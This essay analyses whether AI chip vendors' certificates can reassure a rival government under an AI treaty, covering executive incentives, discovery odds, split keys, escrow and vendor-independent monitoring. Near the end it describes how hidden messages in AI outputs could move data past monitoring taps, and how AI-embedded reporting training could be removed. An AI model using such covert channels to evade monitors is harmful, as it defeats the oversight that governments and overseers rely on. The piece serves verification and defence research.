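The directors also had a commercial reason to want Huang back, since Nvidia's shares rose more than 30% on the day he returned. But the president had visibly helped Huang recover his job, a large personal favour that does not appear in a calculation of the company's gains and losses. A Chinese official deciding whether to trust Nvidia's certificates would probably take it into account. Trump also wrote that Nvidia should fulfil its "Patriotic Duty to protect U.S. National Security" (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). In context he meant compliance with export controls,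 but a phrase that broad could cover other requests.

### Accusations that Nvidia favours China

Many American lawmakers think Nvidia does too little for its government. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of raising profits for years by putting national security at risk (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang, who had long denied that people were smuggling Nvidia's chips into China, publicly acknowledged it for the first time. *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (NPR, 2026) reports that he learned in 2024 of an American investigation into Megaspeed, but Nvidia did not put the company on a "no-sell" list until June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

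Two House committee chairmen have also accused Huang of "willful blindness" (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*, 2026). One of them, John Moolenaar, said Nvidia's top lawyer had revealed a secret agreement with China, under which Nvidia had promised not to move critical technology to the United States so that China would approve its purchase of Mellanox (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar*, 2026). Nvidia says it has complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing.

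If the critics are right, Nvidia protects its foreign business even when powerful people in Washington object, which supports the argument from reputation, but only partly. Lobbying for more sales is legal and public, and a company that does it could still grant a secret request that would hurt its business only if somebody found out.

The accusations may also make Nvidia more willing to cooperate with the government. Its board has set up a committee on national security and export controls. Huang told the senators that Nvidia had deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggled chips, although some customers and countries might not accept it. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate committee, told him that "Allegiance to this country is not negotiable." An executive who has just heard that from a senator, or who has had to profess his loyalty to keep his job, as Tan did, will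 find it harder to refuse an official who asks for help.

### Acting without the board

Producing a false certificate might take only a few employees, and an official could approach them directly. They may own few shares, and a patriotic engineer might see the request as a duty and never tell the directors. The directors' fear of losing customers would then have no influence on the decision.

In 2015, staff at Symantec, an American company that issued certificates for websites, misused this kind of authority. Google discovered that Symantec had certified a key for google.com without Google's permission. Symantec said that employees had done it during internal testing, and dismissed them. Nobody alleged that a government was involved, but the certificate would have passed browsers' ordinary checks. Google noticed it because it appeared in a public log. Chip vendors generally keep no comparable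 log of the certificates they issue for their devices.

It would be harder for a few people to hide a backdoor in a chip's design, unless the weakness looked like a reasonable design choice, as RSA's random number generator did at first.

### Five years left in the job

Executives may also leave before anyone discovers the complicity. If the chance of discovery is 2% a year, complicity has about a 90% chance (0.98<sup>5</sup>) of staying secret for five years. An executive who plans to leave in five years therefore has about a 10% chance of still being in the job when it comes out.

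| Years left in the job | Chance of discovery by then, at 2% a year | At 0.2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 18% | 2% |

The vendor in the earlier example considered all future years, so at a 2% yearly chance of discovery, the threat was worth about 17% of the possible loss. At the same yearly chance, the threat is worth only about 7% of that loss to an executive who cares about the company but ignores everything after the fifth year. This executive refuses to help the government cheat only when the yearly chance of discovery is above about 1.1%, compared with 0.42% for the company.

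A secret arrangement can outlast the executives who agreed to it. In 1945 three American telegraph companies began giving military codebreakers copies of international telegrams. Their executives worried about prosecution, and in 1947 the defence secretary, James Forrestal, assured them of the government's protection. The arrangement became public in 1975, when different people ran the companies and had to answer for it.

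### Owners, staff and split keys

Some executives have far more at stake than others. Huang co-founded Nvidia and owned roughly 3.5% of it in 2025. If Nvidia lost $500 billion of its value, he would lose about $17.5 billion. Even with a 2% yearly chance of discovery, his share of the expected loss would be about $2.9 billion. He might also keep most of his shares after retiring, so leaving the job would not end the risk. No official could secretly offer him that much cash, although the government can offer other things he values, such as his position.

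A hired executive is easier to tempt. Suppose an executive owns $50 million of shares and will sell them when they leave in five years. If exposure cut the share price by a fifth, the executive would lose $10 million. With a 2% yearly chance of discovery, the expected loss is only about $730,000 in today's money. Damage to the executive's own reputation would add to that, and a company could increase the expected loss by requiring former executives to keep their shares for ten years or more.

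Staff can object too. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew it. They could protest because they had found out about the contract. In 2006 Mark Klein, a former AT&T technician, released internal documents about a secret room that gave the NSA access to AT&T's cables. He said he had seen the room three years earlier. The leak embarrassed the company, but Congress passed an immunity law that ended the lawsuit relying on the documents, and AT&T apparently kept cooperating until at least 2013.

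The most direct protection against a single dishonest employee is to split control of the signing key, so that several people must act together to use it. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's naming system, does this with the master key used to authenticate the system's records. At each of two sites, at least three of seven outside representatives must take part before anyone can use the key, and ICANN broadcasts the procedure.

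A chip vendor could protect its root key in the same way. But it certifies millions of chips and cannot gather the keyholders for each one, so lower-level keys presumably sign most certificates automatically. Someone with access to those keys could still issue a false certificate. Split control also doesn't protect against a company whose keyholders all obey the same management. A rival government would be much better protected if the vendor needed the consent of some people who lived abroad, worked for somebody else and could refuse without asking the vendor or its home government.

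## How much assurance reputation gives a rival government

Even if a vendor is firmly deterred from helping its government cheat, the rival government may not know that. Chinese officials reading a signed report from an American data centre would not know what Washington had offered the vendor or threatened it with. How much the report should reassure them depends on how likely they think the vendor is to lie.

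### What a clean report is worth

Suppose the rival government thinks there is a 20% chance that the home government is cheating. Suppose also that if the home government cheats, there is a 10% chance that the vendor helps hide it, and that the chips always expose the cheating if the vendor doesn't help. In 1,000 such situations, the home government cheats in 200 and the vendor covers for it in 20 of them. The chips expose the other 180. In the remaining 800, nobody cheats and the report is clean. The rival government therefore sees 820 clean reports, 20 of which hide cheating, so a clean report lowers its suspicion from 20% to about 2.4%. If the chance that the vendor helps is 50%, 100 out of 900 clean reports hide cheating, and suspicion falls only to about 11%.

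In general, a clean report multiplies the odds of cheating by h. It cuts those odds to a tenth if h is 10%, but only to half if h is 50%.

| Suspicion before the report | After, if h is 1% | If h is 10% | If h is 50% | If h is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.6% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 0.25% | 2.4% | 11% | 18% |
| 50% | 1% | 9% | 33% | 47% |

A government that sees a 20% chance that its rival is cheating, and wants to lower that estimate to 1%, needs h, the chance that the vendor would help hide any cheating, to be no higher than about 4%. Collecting more reports from the same vendor hardly helps, because a vendor that is helping its government can sign many false reports as easily as one.

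Real chips would miss some cheating even if the vendor were honest, for example because the home government had extracted a key without the vendor's help. If an honest chip misses cheating with probability m, then h + (1 − h) × m replaces h in the calculation. With h at 10% and m at 20%, a clean report lowers a 20% suspicion only to about 6.5%. With a perfectly honest vendor, it would still be about 4.8%, so a more trustworthy vendor can add only limited assurance when the hardware is weak.

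The calculation also assumes that the home government decides to cheat before it knows what the vendor will do. A careful government would ask the vendor first and cheat only if it agreed. If there is a 20% chance that the government wants to cheat and a 10% chance that the vendor agrees, the government cheats 2% of the time and every report is clean. The rival government ends up about as confident as in the original calculation, but the report adds nothing because the vendor's reluctance has already prevented most of the cheating. An official would count that reluctance twice by lowering the initial suspicion because the vendor would probably refuse, then lowering it again after seeing a clean report.

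### Why h is hard to estimate

The vendor in the earlier example refused if the yearly chance of discovery was above about 0.42%. If Chinese officials think that chance is equally likely to be 2% or 0.2%, they should put h at 50%, even if the vendor is certain what it would do. They would also have to guess what the American government had offered, whether it had issued a secret order, and who at the company would decide.

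Past cases do little to narrow estimates of how much assurance a vendor's reputation gives a rival government. No chip vendor is known to have been asked to deceive a treaty partner. In the closest cases, most of the cipher firms on Crypto Museum's list cooperated with intelligence agencies, while Apple fought two governments in court.

An official who thinks h is equally likely to be 10% or 90% should use the average, 50%. An official this unsure about the vendor therefore has much less assurance than the 90% estimate would give, and a single clean report cannot show which estimate was right.

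### Higher stakes make complicity more likely

The home government's offers or threats would depend on what it hopes to gain. At a 2% yearly chance of discovery, the vendor in the earlier example expected complicity to cost it about $83 billion. No government would spend that much to win a $50 million commercial dispute, but one might if it thought secret AI development would decide its future security. It could pay the vendor through licences, tariffs and contracts without putting the cost in a budget. Gloria Z similarly writes that vendor collusion "may not be so far-fetched" when national security or trillions of dollars are at stake.

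A government that already has a vendor's cooperation has reason to save it. The political scientist Robert Axelrod pointed out in *The rational timing of surprise* (1979) that using a spy, a cracked code or a double agent usually risks revealing it, so leaders must decide whether to use such a resource now or keep it for something more important. A vendor's willingness to lie is the same kind of resource, so ten years of honest reports about minor matters would be weak evidence of what the vendor would do in a major one.

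The table compares three situations, using invented figures.

| Situation | Suspicion before the report | h | Suspicion after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small commercial dispute | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| A safety test shared between allies | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| A limit on AI training between the United States and China | 30% | 60% | about 20% |

In the commercial dispute, a cloud company might be trying to prove to a customer that nobody read the customer's data. The government has little interest in the outcome, so the vendor's reputation is probably all the assurance the customer needs. Allies sharing a safety test have somewhat more reason to worry, since Crypto AG's owners deceived several NATO members, but an inflated test score would rarely be worth a scandal. Under a limit on training, the home government has a much stronger motive to cheat and to pressure the vendor. The clean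 report removes 98% of the suspicion in the commercial dispute but only about a third in the US–China case.

The rival government also needs more assurance in that case. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models an agreement between two blocs that could each break it and race to build powerful AI. In the model, each bloc values winning the race at about one and a half times the existing balance of power, and breaking the agreement first gives at most a 75% chance of winning. Under these assumptions, even a 10% risk that the race ends in catastrophe could be enough to keep both sides in the agreement.

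A simplified version of the calculation shows how a complicit vendor could weaken a bloc's incentive to stay in the agreement. Suppose the existing balance is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5, and losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. If the bloc that breaks the agreement first has a 75% chance of winning when catastrophe is avoided, breaking it first is worth 0.75 × 1.5, or 1.125, multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe. A bloc does better by staying in if the risk of catastrophe is above about 11%. But if the vendor's false reports hide the violation for a year or two, the longer head start might raise the chance of winning to 90%, and the bloc would do better by staying in only if the risk were above about 26%. A government would therefore gain more from persuading a vendor to help if that vendor could hide cheating well.

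### Reports from two vendors

Requiring reports from two vendors under different governments reduces reliance on either one. Suppose a domestic vendor has a 50% chance of helping the home government cheat, and a foreign vendor has a 10% chance. If their decisions are independent, the chance that both would help is only 5%, and two clean reports would lower a rival government's estimate of the chance of cheating from 20% to about 1.2%. This still relies on reputation, but neither company's reputation has to be as strong.

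Such a rule would answer Gloria Z's objection to relying only on vendors from one country. But buying from two countries would help only if each vendor's chip checked the same thing. In present systems the central processor and the GPU report on different things, so one false report may be enough to hide cheating. The relevant figure is then the chance that at least one vendor helps, which is 55%, and adding a vendor would reduce assurance.

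To get the benefit, the rival government would need to repeat some of the work on the other vendor's chips and compare the results. Baker and colleagues suggest running the same computation on devices from different suppliers, which could expose backdoors that the suppliers had not coordinated. But different chips round numbers differently, so results may not match exactly even if nobody cheated. Researchers have made language-model outputs match exactly across several kinds of Nvidia GPU, but doing this across rival vendors' designs is harder.

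The two vendors may also not be independent. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most advanced AI chips, whichever company designed them. Allied governments can also jointly pressure their vendors, as the American and West German owners of Crypto AG did with other cipher firms. In the worst case, the foreign vendor helps only when the other vendor does too, so the chance that both help is 10% instead of 5%, and the rival government gains nothing over trusting the foreign vendor alone.

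A Chinese second vendor would reassure China most, but the United States would be reluctant to allow Chinese processors into its most sensitive data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, assesses only technical feasibility and leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which could be the hardest part of a two-vendor rule.

### Inspecting chips and opening their designs

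A treaty could give the rival government the right to take away chips of its choice. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) considers a similar measure for export controls, in which officials would ask a buyer at short notice to return randomly chosen chips. The paper rates this measure as relatively invasive.

Random sampling keeps the number of chips to inspect manageable. If a data centre has 10,000 GPUs and the home government has altered 100 of them, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one altered GPU. Destroying 300 would cost $9 million at $30,000 each, the price Baker and colleagues use for an H100. The laboratory work is harder. Baker and colleagues say inspectors could speed it up by stripping many copies of a chip to different depths at once, but a modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so this would use up more chips and equipment.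 *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) warns that quicker tests can miss changes that don't affect a chip's normal behaviour.

Inspectors could also catch false certificates by choosing a report instead of a chip, asking to see the chip that signed it, and having that chip sign a fresh random number in front of them. A key that belonged to no chip would fail this test. A complicit vendor could pass it by burning the key into a real chip and keeping a copy, but it would then need help from people who make the chips, and a larger group is more likely to leak. Inspection therefore reduces how much a rival government has to trust the vendor and gives the vendor more reason to fear discovery.

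Inspectors also need a trustworthy design to compare the chip with. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early proposal for monitoring AI training, left the problem of supply-chain attacks largely unsolved but recommended that AI chip designers use open-source roots of trust. Its examples were Google's OpenTitan project and Caliptra, which Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to build into their products. With an open design, the rival government's engineers can look for a backdoor themselves instead of relying on the vendor's word.

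Vendors are unlikely to publish the design of a whole AI processor. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a separate security processor, simple and small enough that vendors could publish its design without giving away trade secrets. Inspectors could compare the published design with scans of randomly chosen chips. They would also have to check that the rest of the machine depends on the security processor, since Baker and colleagues warn that an open root of trust, such as this processor, could be a decoy.

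Some tampering might survive all of this. Researchers have built a hardware backdoor by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding or moving any circuitry, and the change is very hard to see even with an electron microscope. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) reviewed the available countermeasures, found that none was sufficient on its own, and recommended several layers of defence. Open designs can remove much of the need to trust a vendor's engineering, but they don't change who holds the certifying keys.

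### Sharing control of the keys

The rival government could hold some of those keys itself. Its inspectors might visit a data centre before it opened, watch each chip sign a random number and add their own signature to the chip's certificate. The vendor could then no longer certify a chip that doesn't exist without the inspectors' consent, and the rival would have almost no need to rely on the vendor's reputation to prevent false certificates.

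It would not stop a vendor that kept copies of its real chips' secret keys. Each chip could create its own key during the visit, but the inspectors would then have to trust the circuit that creates it, which brings back the problem of open designs. Gloria Z mentions a physically unclonable function as one possible answer. This is a circuit that derives a key from tiny accidental differences between chips, so nobody has to assign one. Researchers are still studying such circuits, and a dishonest vendor might record the key while testing the chip.

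The vendor's power to approve new firmware matters just as much. Baker and colleagues suggest that revoking the vendor's key could transfer this power to a verifier the parties choose. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a version in which several states must agree before anyone can change the rules the chips enforce.

Shared control gives each state a veto, which it could abuse. A rival government might refuse to certify new chips to hold back the other side's AI industry. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a worse possibility, in which one state secretly finds a way around the chips' restrictions and then refuses to sign any change to the rules, while every other state remains bound. Requiring, say, four signatures out of five would prevent a single state from blocking a repair, but it would also let the other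 four overrule the rival government.

Closing one route reduces h by less than the chance that the vendor would have taken it, because the government can ask for another. Suppose a vendor has a 50% chance of agreeing to sign a false certificate but, because a backdoor is riskier for it, only a 20% chance of agreeing to build one in. If shared keys rule out false certificates, the government will ask for a backdoor instead, and h will fall to 20% rather than zero.

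### Money in escrow

Customers may not punish a vendor for deceiving a foreign government, so a treaty could require the vendor to deposit money with a neutral institution and forfeit it if a tribunal found that the vendor had helped its government cheat. The deposit would work like the collateral in Klein and Leffler's model, strengthening reputation by adding to L, the amount the vendor stands to lose.

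Escrow is least useful where discovery is unlikely. With a 0.2% yearly chance of discovery and a 10% discount rate, each dollar in escrow adds only about two cents to the deterrent. The vendor in the earlier example would need another $520 billion at risk before it would refuse an offer worth $20 billion. Few companies could deposit that much, and one that did would give up what the money could have earned elsewhere.

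The home government could also secretly promise to repay the vendor for a lost deposit. A tribunal would have to judge each case, and if it demands strong proof, the vendor will rarely lose its deposit. If it accepts weak evidence, the rival government has a reason to make false accusations, especially if the money goes to the accuser. A more practical rule might take part of the deposit whenever the vendor refuses an agreed inspection or fails to present a chip. These violations would be easy to prove, and the amount at stake would not need to be so large.

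### Protecting whistleblowers

A whistleblower programme would raise the chance of discovery rather than the size of the loss, and could give the rival government evidence directly. Baker and colleagues propose showing employees some of their employer's claims so they can recognise a false one. Employees would meet the verifiers regularly in person, which would make it harder for a government to keep a potential whistleblower away. Rewards and anonymous reporting could encourage people to come forward.

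A programme that makes insiders more likely to talk would help more if more people knew about the cheating. Someone with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip's design would normally require several layers of approval and leave a paper trail, so many people would learn of it. A false certificate might involve only 20 people. Under Grimes's lowest leak rate, making each of them ten times as likely to talk would raise the yearly chance of discovery to only 0.08%, too low to deter the vendor in the earlier example. Under the highest rate, the chance would rise to about 4.9%, which would easily deter the vendor.

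The home government would have to let employees of a strategically important company talk to foreign officials, possibly about matters it treats as secret. It would worry that the employees might reveal trade secrets or become spies. Baker and colleagues would limit the conversations to a narrow list of agreed questions. They also expect AI systems to replace some of the staff these programmes depend on. As a countermeasure, those systems could be trained to report violations, although someone at the company could remove that training.

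### Verification without the vendor

Baker and colleagues do not rely on the vendor's reputation. They consider the possibility that a government could coordinate chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users against the verifier. They think extensive disclosure of designs and inspection of hardware might make an AI chip's own security features usable despite an untrusted supply chain. But verifiers could find a flaw that no software update can fix, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

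One option is to use separate monitoring devices. Network taps would record data passing between chips, while sensors would measure things such as power use. Both governments could examine these devices beforehand, and their makers could design them for security instead of speed. Some could be added to existing data centres.

Such devices have to infer from outside what a chip is doing, so they may miss a small amount of hidden work. Precise monitoring might require millions of devices, one for every AI chip, and the most thorough taps would require changes to the equipment that connects the chips. The monitoring devices could also have backdoors. Baker and colleagues think these problems are less severe than those of AI chips, but they expect both approaches to be open to circumvention until research progresses substantially.

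Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft, goes further and tries to avoid any chip that both governments must trust. The draft considers it unlikely that states will trust commercial vendors to hold out against foreign governments, "let alone their own governments". It would work roughly as follows:

1. Network taps compute hashes of the data entering and leaving the AI servers. The rival government receives only the hashes, and the home government keeps the data.
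2. The rival government later chooses some of the hashes at random. The home government must put the matching data into a sealed room inside its data centre.
3. Each government has its own computer in the room, built from hardware it trusts. Both computers repeat the AI work and check whether the agreement allowed it.
4. If the computers agree, a short verdict leaves the room. If they disagree, the two governments investigate.

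The data travels through glass fibres, and splitters give both sides a copy of everything that leaves. The splitters have no electronics, so inspectors can check them with a microscope. The home government can see that no secrets are escaping, and the rival government does not have to rely on a certificate from the other side's vendor.

This replaces reputation with physical security, so guards, cameras and inspections must ensure that no cable bypasses the taps. Each government also needs a computer that it can trust completely, which is hard to get even when it controls the supply chain. The repeated work has to give the same result as the original, and the parties need a way to tell cheating from a fault. Cankaya hopes to keep the cost below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%, but nobody has yet built the whole system.

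In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed design for one part of it, a gateway for all the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. They estimate that a data centre with 100,000 GPUs would need at most 1,260 petabytes to store a year of outgoing data. Disks for that much data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

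The gateway is meant to stop the results of a forbidden program from leaving unnoticed, but it would not directly stop the home government from running one. Hidden messages in the AI system's ordinary answers could still carry out tens of megabits per second. At 30 megabits per second, the home government could send out a one-terabyte model in about three days. Preventing this depends on making AI computations exactly repeatable or removing the random variation in which a message could hide.

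Even an imperfect check can add a lot of assurance if it does not depend on the vendor. Suppose h, the chance that the vendor would help its government hide cheating, is 50%, and separate monitoring would miss cheating 20% of the time. If the rival government initially sees a 20% chance of cheating, clean results from both the chips and the monitoring lower that to about 2.4%. Without the monitoring, h would have to fall to 10% to give the same assurance. The rival government can also test a monitoring device much more easily than it can test a company's willingness to disobey its government.

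Governments that need an agreement before such systems are ready would have to accept more intrusive measures. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access to data centres can often substitute for technology that does not yet exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, is stricter. If verification cannot give sufficient assurance, the owner would have to switch the AI chips off, and inspectors or other approved methods would continually confirm that they stayed off.
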